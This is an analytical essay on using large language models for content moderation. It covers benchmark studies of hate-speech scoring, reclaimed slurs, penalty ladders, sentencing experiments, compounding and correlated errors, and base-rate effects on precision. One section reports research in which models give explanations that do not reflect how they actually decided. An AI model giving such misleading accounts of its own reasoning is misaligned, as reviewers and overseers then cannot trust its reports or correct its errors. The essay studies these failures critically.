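*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. Fasching and Lelkes combined 125 groups with a fixed set of hateful phrases and calls to action, so that the systems saw the same insults about each group. They also wrote neutral and positive sentences to check for wrongful flags. The systems were four general LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API, an older Google service that scores text for toxicity.

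On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's averaged 0.417.

These gaps do not necessarily mean that the systems would rule differently, because each has its own cut-off. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 would count as a violation on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. Scores from OpenAI's service also varied widely between sentences, and its average for attacks on "woke people" was near its cut-off, which suggests that it flagged some of them and let others through.

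The positive sentences show a clearer difference in principle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's scores suit a platform that bans slurs whatever the tone, while OpenAI's suit one that bans only attacks. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, so they measured how the models behave without a rule to apply. A detailed prompt might narrow the difference, but the models' built-in tendencies would still affect cases the rules don't cover.

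Changing the model can therefore change a platform's rules in practice, even if nobody edits them. Meta's move from Gemini to Muse Spark could have this effect. Outsiders often cannot check for such changes because Facebook, Instagram and X do not say which models they use, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication.

### Language, dialect and reclaimed slurs

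The systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested also scored identical attacks differently depending on the group targeted. Average scores were 0.822 for sexual orientation and 0.786 for race, but 0.557 for level of education and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Many platforms give special protection to race and sexual orientation but not to hobbies or schooling, so this difference is not always an error. It is an error if the platform's rules protect a group, such as people of a particular class, and the model tends to miss attacks on that group.

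*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts, either by stating it or by using dialect, without otherwise changing the text. Four LLMs changed some of their hate speech labels as a result. How often this happened depended on the model's size, the kind of sign and the ethnicity. This makes missing context harder to fix, because a platform may need to tell the model who is speaking, but the same information can trigger a biased judgement.

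Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of friendship within the group. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. The text of a post rarely shows whether the author does, so some of the systems' disagreement with the annotators may come from missing information.

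The systems still scored only between -0.10 and 0.30 overall on a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Nearly all scored below zero on the n-word, and they did best on the b-word. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI designed to moderate conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than every system except GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service. Those two were more accurate only when the prompt included definitions.

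Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a rule on hate that covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Friendly, reclaimed uses of slurs do not do this, but the model overwhelmingly classified both reclaimed and hostile uses as hate. The rule's wording was adequate for these cases, and the model applied it wrongly.

Counter-speech, which answers or exposes abuse, often repeats the abusive words, as the teacher's post does. Chance and Chang asked models to choose among eight contexts, including quotation, recollection and counter-speech. Adding definitions improved overall accuracy for most models but lowered it on posts with the b-word, and one model began to use only three of the eight. Chance and Chang do not give a separate error rate for counter-speech.

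Some benchmarks count the wrong answer on such posts as correct. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten datasets and sorted every post into "safe" or "unsafe". One post, labelled "unsafe", reports police firing tear gas at a crowd calling for peace. OpenAI's moderation service matched the label. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma called the post safe, which was scored as wrong but would have been right on a platform that allows news about violence.

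There is less evidence for languages other than English. Fasching and Lelkes tested only English, but cite earlier work in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and worse in other languages. Meta's figure for language coverage does not measure how accurate its systems are in each language. A platform that measures only its overall error rate could miss a serious problem in a language with few cases, because English cases would dominate the average.

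### Compared with older classifiers

Older classifiers often did worse, so these failures do not show that platforms should return to them. Perspective API was near the bottom in Chance and Chang's tests. When Fasching and Lelkes tested positive sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, but Perspective averaged around 0.1. It gave positive sentences about "stupid people" an average of 0.596, apparently because of the insulting name. Mistral's newer moderation service, which is built on an LLM, also averaged around 0.1, so using an LLM does not guarantee that a system handles context well.

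*xList-Hate* (2026) similarly reports, in its review of earlier research, that prompted LLMs are more sensitive to context but that different models apply different criteria. An LLM can also consider material that many classifiers never receive, such as the thread and the exception for quoted threats. This gives it a chance of judging the teacher's case correctly, while a classifier that scores only her quoted sentence has almost none.

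LLMs can also help where no suitable classifier exists. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with hate speech classifiers for particular languages and countries, and found none for Kenya. A platform can prompt an LLM there immediately, but it still needs local experts to label a gold set so that it can measure how often the LLM is wrong.

### Writing rules for models

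In 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti recommended that people writing rules for LLMs use headings, bold type and lists, and put frequent or important categories early. They also recommended telling the model to reason step by step, defining key terms, keeping categories narrow, and stating what each category excludes before what it includes. Later tests support some of this advice and complicate the rest.

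The tests by Palla and colleagues support the advice on layout, as the structured version did best and the wordy version did worst. Adding facts and examples to a policy also improved accuracy on average, though not equally for every category. A longer prompt therefore seems to help when it adds information and hurt when it only adds words.

Step-by-step reasoning now looks less dependable. Dong and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3.1 and GLM-4.5 with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered both models' scores at finding several violations in one post. In tests with changing rules, it raised DeepSeek's score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM's from 0.57 to 0.55. It also increased DeepSeek's average response time from about 10 seconds to 70. However, DeepSeek v3.1 was one of three LLMs that produced the test's labels, and people settled only the cases where all three disagreed, so reasoning might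 have moved its answers away from labels it had helped to create. Even so, a platform should measure the benefit of reasoning before accepting the delay.

When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. A platform using it this way would remove fewer friendly posts but would probably miss more abuse.

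The definitions also changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the prompt, such as "low opinion", appeared throughout the models' reasons for labelling a post derogatory, whether or not the label was right. Reviewers should not take rulebook wording in an explanation as proof that the model applied the rule correctly.

Past decisions may be more useful than further definitions. In tests by Dong and colleagues, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised scores on changing rules by 0.03 on average. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, providing similar past cases improved a model called Jev by 5 to 22 points on choosing the exact outcome, although Laya gained much less.

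*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that finds past cases resembling the new one and counts each sufficiently similar case as a vote, based on its label. When the rules change, staff relabel the old cases instead of rewriting a prompt. This avoids sensitivity to the wording of rules, but makes the choice of past cases critical. The teacher's post shares its most striking words with real threats, so the vote could easily favour removing it if the past cases include no examples of people quoting threats to condemn them.

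## Errors in suggested enforcement actions

An LLM can name the right rule and still suggest the wrong penalty, because choosing a penalty takes more information. A reviewer mostly needs the post and its context to choose a policy area, but to choose a penalty they also need to know how serious the violation was, whether the user intended it and what the user has done before.

Researchers have studied how to choose penalties far less than how to label abuse. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all published work on abuse stops once a classifier labels something benign or malicious. Wilson's team at Meta lists the possible actions as doing nothing, strikes, warnings, reduced visibility, identity checks, deletion, temporary bans and permanent loss of the account.

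### From a removed post to a suspension

Many platforms impose heavier penalties for each further violation. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike brings a warning. From two to six strikes, users lose particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops them from creating any content for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and later ones for 30. However, according to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, the company may close an account after a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content.

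An enforcement ladder is meant to keep penalties proportionate to the severity of violations. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats each action as suitable for a range of severity and lets the ranges overlap, so more than one action can be proportionate to the same violation. A fair test of an LLM's suggestions would likewise accept several actions for most cases, but would still count closing an account over a mild insult as an error.

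The invented platform responds to one strike in a year with a warning, two with a seven-day suspension, three with a 30-day suspension and four with account closure. The LLM mistakes the teacher's quotation for a minor threat and suggests "remove; one strike". The reviewer accepts the suggestion, so the platform removes the teacher's post and gives her a warning.

Two months later she calls a school governor "a spineless idiot", which does break the platform's rule against personal insults. The LLM chooses the correct policy area, finds one earlier strike and suggests a seven-day suspension. The suggestion follows the ladder, but with an accurate record she would have received only a warning. If she appeals, a reviewer who looks only at the insult will uphold the suspension.

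### History, intent and missing options

The teacher's suspension comes from a mistaken history. Omissions from the history can make the suggested action too lenient. If the case file leaves out a man's two earlier threats, he may get a first offender's warning for the third.

An LLM can also misread a complete history. Meta's strikes expire after a year, some violations don't result in one, and a successful appeal removes one. A model that receives a plain list of past removals may count entries that no longer apply. Ordinary software can count valid strikes exactly, so a platform has little reason to use an LLM for this. Wilson and colleagues describe hand-written rules as the traditional way to choose an action.

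The rules for escalating penalties may themselves be unclear. Meta's page *Restricting accounts* sets the standard 30-day restriction at ten strikes, while its page *Disabling accounts* allows 30-day restrictions, or closure, after five. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) notes the contradiction. An LLM prompted with both pages could cite Meta's rules to support either limiting a few features of an account with six strikes or closing it.

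Platforms may also ask for a penalty without establishing intent. In comments to the Oversight Board for that decision, some users said strangers had taken over their accounts and Meta had then closed the accounts. In such a case, the content breaks the rules and the policy area is correct, but the penalty falls on the victim of the takeover.

Intent is even harder to judge from a like or a save. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) records that Meta's rules began in July 2025 to allow it to close accounts that like or save child abuse content. The previous version mentioned only restricting features. Some people who save such a post are collecting it, but others may have tapped by accident or wanted to keep evidence for a report.

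Sometimes a platform does not offer the right penalty. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Its main penalty between a warning and closure is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. If a smaller account deserved more than a warning but less than closure, an LLM would have almost nothing to suggest.

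### What sentencing experiments show

Few public tests cover LLMs that recommend moderation penalties. Even *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a Meta paper on moderation at industrial scale, is about classifying content under a policy rather than choosing penalties. The nearest evidence comes from criminal sentencing, where a model also has to choose a penalty for an established violation. Courts have fuller files and more detailed law than moderators, so the error rates will not carry over to moderation, but the kinds of error might.

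Some results favour LLMs. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. A pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges*, found that LLMs' sentences correlated strongly with those courts had imposed and that the LLMs answered consistently across repeated runs. Such consistency would appeal to a platform whose reviewers give different penalties for the same post. However, correlation does not show that the sentences were the right length, because it would still be perfect if a model added a year to every court sentence.

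In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They asked 16 LLMs for prison terms and found inconsistency and bias across the models. Demographic details had the strongest effects. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer, and models whose prison terms were closer to the courts' tended to be more biased. This may be because the models had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits.

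Bias can also favour minority groups. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, six LLMs recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mostly in scenarios that made sexual orientation prominent. A platform that checked only for harsher treatment of minorities would miss this bias.

Models may also default to a standard penalty. *JusticeAxis* (2026) compares models' judgments with the courts' in 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. When commercial models differed from the court, they gave the statute's default outcome instead of weighing the circumstances. In moderation, a default could be too severe or too lenient. A warning for a first violation suits the teacher's insult, but would be dangerously lenient for the man's note about her colleague.

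*Outraged AI* (2025) gives a weaker reason to expect severe suggestions. In an economic game, people and LLMs could pay to punish an unfair split. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the LLMs' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The models included GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, which are now old, and the game is very different from moderation casework. But a platform can easily test for the same pattern by giving its model mild, moderate and grave versions of one violation and checking whether the suggested penalty rises with the gravity.

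Platforms should not assume that an LLM can predict which users will offend again. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used an LLM to predict reoffending among criminal defendants. The predictions added no explanatory power beyond the ordinary data about the defendants.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

An LLM can give a reason for its suggestion, such as "Suspend for seven days: second violation in two months." Meta considers this a major advantage. According to NDTV's *Inside Meta's Child Safety*, the company says its current automated systems largely rely on probability scores, while the newer models under test explain every decision in plain text, which makes enforcement easier to audit and errors easier to diagnose.

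The explanation is also generated text, though, and may not describe how the model arrived at the suggestion. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it names the factors that determined the answer, which differs from the faithfulness of a summary. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 in which superficial features of a prompt determined models' answers, while the models wrote elaborate justifications based on other reasons.

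Those experiments used planted cues and older models, but the problem also appears in current models on ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work finding that frontier models may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Its own tests also found cases where a model's written reasoning left out important parts of the decision. A moderation model with the same weakness could agree that a post deserves a suspension, agree in a separate run that a warning is enough, and give a sensible reason each time.

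Explanations still carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, other models predicted an LLM's behaviour better after reading its explanation. However, about 7% of frontier models' explanations, and about 15% of those from two very small models, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. Explanations helped most on diabetes data and least on a set of moral dilemmas, and choosing a penalty is probably more like the moral dilemmas.

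Models that reason at length before answering may be more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that found a substantial difference, but the comparison used only one kind of planted hint on one multiple-choice test. The paper also cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in more natural settings.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the practical danger is misplaced trust, because written reasoning can persuade people even when it does not reflect how the model decided. A reviewer can check the facts in an explanation, such as whether the teacher has an earlier strike. Checking whether the strike mattered takes an experiment, in which the platform deletes the strike from a copy of the file and runs the model again several times. If the model still suggests a suspension, the strike was not decisive, although it may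 have been one of two causes that were each sufficient by themselves.

### How far each action can be undone

The harm from a wrong suggestion depends heavily on whether the platform can reverse the action.

| Action | What the platform can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or removing a post | The post | The readers it would have had that week |
| Adding a strike | A clean record | Time lost to penalties that the strike made heavier |
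| Suspending an account | Access | Missed sales, messages and support |
| Closing an account | The account, if the data still exist | Customers and contacts who have moved on |
| Reporting a user to the authorities | Very little; it can send a correction | Control over who reads the accusation and what they do |

Users can find even the mildest of these actions hard to reverse. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes an example in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok removed a video in which a Full Fact staff member explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. It cited "violent and criminal behaviour", added a strike and rejected Full Fact's appeal. It lifted the strike only after Full Fact completed a quiz on the guidelines. After Full Fact published its complaint in April 2026, TikTok restored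 the video and confirmed a moderation error. TikTok had said that automated systems identified the supposed violation, but not what kind of systems, so the case cannot be counted as an LLM error. Full Fact also did not learn whether a person had ever watched the video.

Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* explains that people with a first violation of an eligible policy can either appeal the strike or clear it by completing an exercise, and that millions of users have removed strikes through the exercise. The exercise is quick, but an innocent user who chooses it may leave Meta with no sign that the strike was a mistake. The number of successful appeals will then understate the number of wrongful strikes.

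Platforms can reduce lasting harm by adding mild actions to their enforcement options. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, a website responds to a suspicious login by asking for a code sent by text message instead of blocking the person, so a genuine user loses only a few seconds. They built a system for Meta that uses past results to predict the effect of each available action and then picks one. Compared with hand-written rules, it cut automated data collection by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook without measurable harm to ordinary use. Better choices of action can therefore reduce abuse without a better detector. However, they do not present the system as an LLM, and it balances total abuse against total inconvenience without accounting for what a particular user deserves.

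### Accounts closed over alleged child exploitation

A platform that closes an account for child sexual exploitation imposes a severe penalty and makes one of the worst accusations it can. In 2025, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans they considered mistaken, many of which were for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several of their cases.

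A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, on both Instagram and Facebook. A 21-year-old woman from Texas, banned for just over two weeks, wondered whether a photograph of herself and a friend in bikini tops had triggered an AI system. Meta did not tell her which post had led to the ban.

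Similar complaints continued in 2026. WMAR-2 News, a television station in Baltimore, reported on a private tutor and a college student who lost their Instagram accounts over alleged child exploitation. Both got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta, which did not comment. The Oversight Board accepted comments from more than 750 people for its account-ban decision, and many of them also described false accusations of this kind.

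These reports show that wrongful closures happened, since Meta reversed some of them and told Ryan it had made a mistake. We can't tell from them how common such closures are, because journalists chose which cases to raise and some people who complain of a false accusation will have broken the rule. Meta acknowledged a problem with wrongful bans of Facebook groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem.

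The reports also do not identify the software, which could be an image classifier, a system that analyses behaviour, an LLM or several tools together. In July 2026, Neumann and colleagues wrote that LLMs were not yet widely deployed to moderate independently, whereas the Financial Times had reported that they already handled half of Meta's review requests. Neither statement shows what closed a particular account. In Ryan's case, a person apparently made the same mistake as the software had before.

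A report to the authorities is even harder to take back, because restoring the user's account would not withdraw it. When Meta finds child exploitation content, it reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such tips. Meta sent over 2 million reports in the third quarter of 2025, of which over 1.6 million concerned shared photos and videos of abuse and over 486,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. It published no error rate with these figures. Ryan told the BBC he feared the police would knock on his door.

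Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) announced an LLM that looks for "signposting", meaning advertisements that seem harmless but that Meta strongly suspects of directing people to illegal material elsewhere. Older tools that match known images cannot detect these advertisements, because the illegal material is not in them. The LLM has to infer a hidden purpose from innocent-looking text, so a wrongly flagged advertiser may find it difficult to disprove the accusation. Meta does not report how often the LLM is wrong, or whether a flag from the LLM is enough to close an account.

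### What leniency costs

A platform could avoid most wrongful closures by rarely closing accounts, but other people would be harmed. The New Indian Express' *Meta deploys new AI tools to tackle child sexual exploitation* reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026. If Meta had left up even one in a thousand of them, over 33,000 would have remained online.

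Platforms also leave up violating material that users have already reported. Taylor's *Meta left AI videos of athlete abuse up after user reports* is a second-hand account of a test by the news outlet Futurism, whose reporters flagged ten Facebook pages with AI-generated videos of older coaches touching young athletes. Facebook cleared eight of the pages a week later, then removed them after the reporters contacted Meta directly. Meta admitted mistakes, but it is unclear from Taylor's account whether people, classifiers or LLMs had cleared the pages.

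Light penalties can fail even when a platform applies them repeatedly. In the Oversight Board's case, a man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the images only after she complained to employees she knew. In its first internal review, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It identified the threats only in a second review, and then closed the account. Before that, Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction stopped the man from broadcasting live but still let him publish ordinary posts, which he used to make his threats.

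## How errors build up across steps and repeat at volume

Language models summarise a case, then recommend a policy area, then suggest an enforcement action, so an error in the summary can cause errors in the next two steps. The number of faulty cases also grows with volume. An error in 1% of cases causes few problems on a small forum, but on a platform with 100,000 cases a day it means 1,000 faulty cases daily.

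### Three small error rates in a row

Suppose the invented platform handles 100,000 cases a day and an LLM performs all three steps. The model makes a material error in 4% of summaries. When the summary is sound, it chooses the wrong policy area 5% of the time. When the summary and policy area are both sound, it suggests the wrong action 3% of the time.

| Step | Cases that arrive free of error | Error rate | Cases that first go wrong here |
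|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 |
| Policy area | 96,000 | 5% | 4,800 |
| Suggested action | 91,200 | 3% | 2,736 |

After all three steps, 88.5% of cases (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97) are free of error. About 11,500 cases a day, more than one in nine, contain at least one error, even though no single step is wrong more than 5% of the time.

The multiplication works because each rate covers only the cases that reached that step without an error. If a platform instead knows how often each step is wrong across all cases, including those that arrive with a faulty summary, multiplying the rates can mislead. With rates of 4%, 5% and 3% again, 12% of cases would contain an error if every error fell on a different case, but only 5% would if the errors all fell on the same difficult cases. To learn which figure is closer, the platform has to follow whole cases from the file to the action.

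Testing each step separately can also miss the effect of errors made in earlier steps. If experts write the summaries used to test an LLM's policy area recommendations, the score doesn't measure how the LLM handles a summary that leaves out the teacher's condemnation.

Fixing an early step helps slightly less than it seems to. If the platform halves its summary errors, 2,000 more cases a day reach the second step with accurate summaries, but about 160 of them still go wrong later.

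### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

Some of the 11,500 cases will still end in the right action. Suppose a summary lists two earlier strikes for a man who posted a serious threat, when he has only one. If the platform closes accounts for any serious threat, it will close his either way.

Two errors can also offset each other. The summary might soften a note that says "You won't get home" to "a hostile remark", but if the LLM also tends to label every hostile remark a threat, the note still gets the right label by accident. This makes the system hard to improve, because if staff fix only the labelling error, the system starts to miss softened threats and the fix seems to have made it worse.

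Other errors grow from one step to the next. When the summary of the teacher's post omits her condemnation, the LLM chooses "threats" as the policy area and then suggests removal and a strike. The reviewer sees that the summary, policy area and action all agree, and may take this as confirmation. But the LLM based the policy area and action on the faulty summary, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it is correct.

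Suppose that 60% of the cases that first go wrong in the summary end in the wrong action, along with 70% of those that first go wrong in the policy area and all of those that first go wrong in the action. The platform would then take 2,400 + 3,360 + 2,736 wrong actions, about 8,500 a day. In the other 3,000 or so faulty cases, the action is right but the record contains an error. For example, the user may receive a notice that names the wrong rule.

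A platform can limit the damage from an omission in the summary by giving the LLM the full file again when it chooses the policy area. This is expensive for long files, though, and an LLM that missed the condemnation once may miss it again.

### Why rare violations lead to many wrongful actions

An LLM's error rate says little about its precision until one knows how many of the items were violations in the first place. Suppose an LLM finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. The 1% is its false-positive rate, and the denominator is all harmless items, whether or not the LLM flagged them. For every 100,000 items, the results are:

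| Share of items that violate | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 40% | 36,000 | 600 | 98% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

The LLM is equally good in every row. When violations are rare, there are so many harmless items that 1% of them outnumber all the violations.

Rates as low as the one in the first row are realistic for a platform that scans everything. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08%. Prevalence counts views rather than posts, so it only roughly indicates the share of posts that violate policy. If 0.2% of posts violated policy, an LLM that finds 90% of violations would need a false-positive rate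 of 0.02% to reach 90% precision, a fiftieth of the rate in the table.

Meta's figure of less than 0.1% wrongly removed is a share of all content rather than of removals. This makes it close to a false-positive rate, so it is compatible with about one in ten removals being a mistake.

The third row resembles a queue of cases, where far more of the posts are violations because users and classifiers have already picked out suspicious ones. The 98% precision is probably an overestimate, however, because the harmless posts in a queue also looked suspicious to somebody, as the teacher's did. If the LLM wrongly flags 10% of those harmless posts instead of 1%, precision falls to 86%.

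A platform can easily misread its own tests because the share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on how common violations are. An LLM might score 99% on a test set in which half the items are violations. If staff then let it scan every new post, where 0.5% are violations, two out of three flags would be wrong. Users can also lower precision without any change to the software. If an organised group reports so many harmless posts that only 5% of the queue violates the rules, the precision of an LLM with a 1% false-positive rate falls from 98% to 83%.

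### One fault, thousands of cases

Every case passes through the same prompt and the same model, so many errors are not random, although the arithmetic so far assumes they are.

Suppose 1,000 posts a day quote a threat in order to condemn it. If human reviewers misjudge 5% of them, and their errors are independent, the platform wrongly removes about 50 a day, and between 36 and 64 on about 95% of days. Now suppose an LLM judges all of these posts correctly on 19 days out of 20. On the remaining day, somebody has edited the prompt and dropped the exception for quoted threats, and the LLM removes all 1,000. The average is still 50 wrongful removals a day, but they all happen on one day in 20, when everyone who quoted a threat to condemn it loses their post.

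An edit to the public rules, an update to the model or an ordinary software fault can do the same. Meta reported that a bug raised false positives by more than 100% during a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025, but it didn't say which kind of system had the bug. Automated mistakes can also happen without a language model. Meta wrongly removed accounts linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2026 and traced the error to a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

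Some faults persist and affect the same people repeatedly. For example, a charity might publish 20 threatening messages a year, each with a comment condemning it. If human reviewers err 5% of the time, the charity should expect to lose one post. If an LLM always misreads this kind of post, the charity could lose all 20, even if the LLM is more accurate than the reviewers across all cases.

Human mistakes are less scattered than this comparison implies, so the contrast with LLMs is one of degree. Reviewers share guidelines, training and managers, and a bad instruction can mislead a whole team. For example, Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose on both platforms in the third quarter of 2025, largely because the company had changed its reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

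A shared fault is also easier to repair, because staff can fix its effects all at once. If the platform records which prompt and model version handled each case, staff can find all 1,000 removals from the bad day, run them again with the corrected prompt and restore the posts. They can't do that for 1,000 mistakes made by dozens of human reviewers over 20 days, because nothing in the records connects the mistakes.

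### Why a second model catches less than expected

A platform might use a second LLM to choose the policy area again, and send the case to a person whenever the two models disagree. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of 100,000 cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 250 cases (5% of 5%).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different LLMs make mistakes independently. They used the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 LLMs to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

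On the Stanford leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

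These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a platform also needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case. If the only possible answers are "violation" and "no violation", two wrong answers always match, so the rate of shared errors depends only on how often both models are wrong together. If there are several policy areas to choose from, the models can choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement will still send the case to a person.

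The two models described earlier are each wrong in 5,000 of 100,000 cases. Suppose the second is wrong in 40% of the cases the first gets wrong. The 40% is an invented figure for the likelihood that a case hard for one model is also hard for the other. Suppose also that each case has four possible policy areas, three of them wrong.

| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 250 | 2,000 |
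| Share of those with the same wrong answer | 33% | 60% |
| Errors that no disagreement reveals | 83 | 1,200 |

The correlated pair lets through about 14 times as many errors as the 83 the platform would expect from multiplying the two error rates. The second model is still worth its cost, as long as nobody relies on that estimate. The models disagree in 6,800 cases, and a person who decides those correctly will fix 3,800 of the first model's 5,000 errors.

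Kim and colleagues used general knowledge questions, and errors in moderation may overlap less. Fasching and Lelkes found wide differences between systems that scored the same hateful sentences. A platform can measure the overlap by running both models on a set of cases labelled by experts and counting those that both get wrong.

The problem is harder to see when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and scored the other models as if its answers were correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against true answers before trusting the error rates.

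This affects how far outsiders can rely on platforms' statistics. In March 2026, Meta said it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect the change. In its next enforcement report, Meta said nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08% over two quarters because it had used LLMs to close gaps in enforcement. The fall may well be real, but if the models that measure nudity miss the same images as the models that remove it, both counts will omit those images and the improvement will look larger than it is.

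If different LLMs make correlated errors, the same user could also be misjudged on several platforms. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 employers each use a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants, then interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so errors don't explain the whole gap. Still, if one company's LLM keeps misreading a user's harmless posts, a different model on another platform may misread them too.

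### Mistakes that return as evidence

Errors also repeat over time, because platforms store their decisions and use them again.

The teacher's seven-day suspension, which rested on a wrongful strike, is the simplest example. If 1,000 users receive such a strike and 200 of them commit a minor violation within the year, the platform suspends all 200 as it did her. Anyone who checks these suspensions against the case files will mark all 200 as correct, so the measured error rate for the second decision stays at zero even as the harm grows.

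A wrongful strike can also affect how the LLM reads the user's next post. "You won't get home", said between friends, could be a threat or a harmless remark, and an earlier strike for threats in the file makes a threat seem more likely. If the LLM then adds a second strike, the first looks more justified. The platform can prevent this by withholding the history until the LLM has chosen a policy area. A few rules need the history, such as one that defines harassment as repeated contact, but most don't.

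When a platform reverses a strike, it should also recalculate every penalty that the strike made heavier. Otherwise a user may stay suspended because of a strike that is no longer on their record. Penalties can also remain in force after the rules behind them have been dropped. In December 2025 Meta said it was continuing to review banned accounts, partly to make sure that no ban rested on a policy that no longer existed.

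Mistakes in some users' cases can spread to other users' cases through training data. Suppose a platform trains its next model on last month's rulings, which included 1,000 posts that quoted a threat to condemn it. The LLM suggested removing 600 of these posts, and hurried reviewers corrected 100 of those suggestions. The other 500 posts enter the training data labelled as genuine threats, so the new model learns from examples in which half of all such posts are labelled as violations. If the platform tests the new model against rulings from the same month, it will also count repeated errors as correct.

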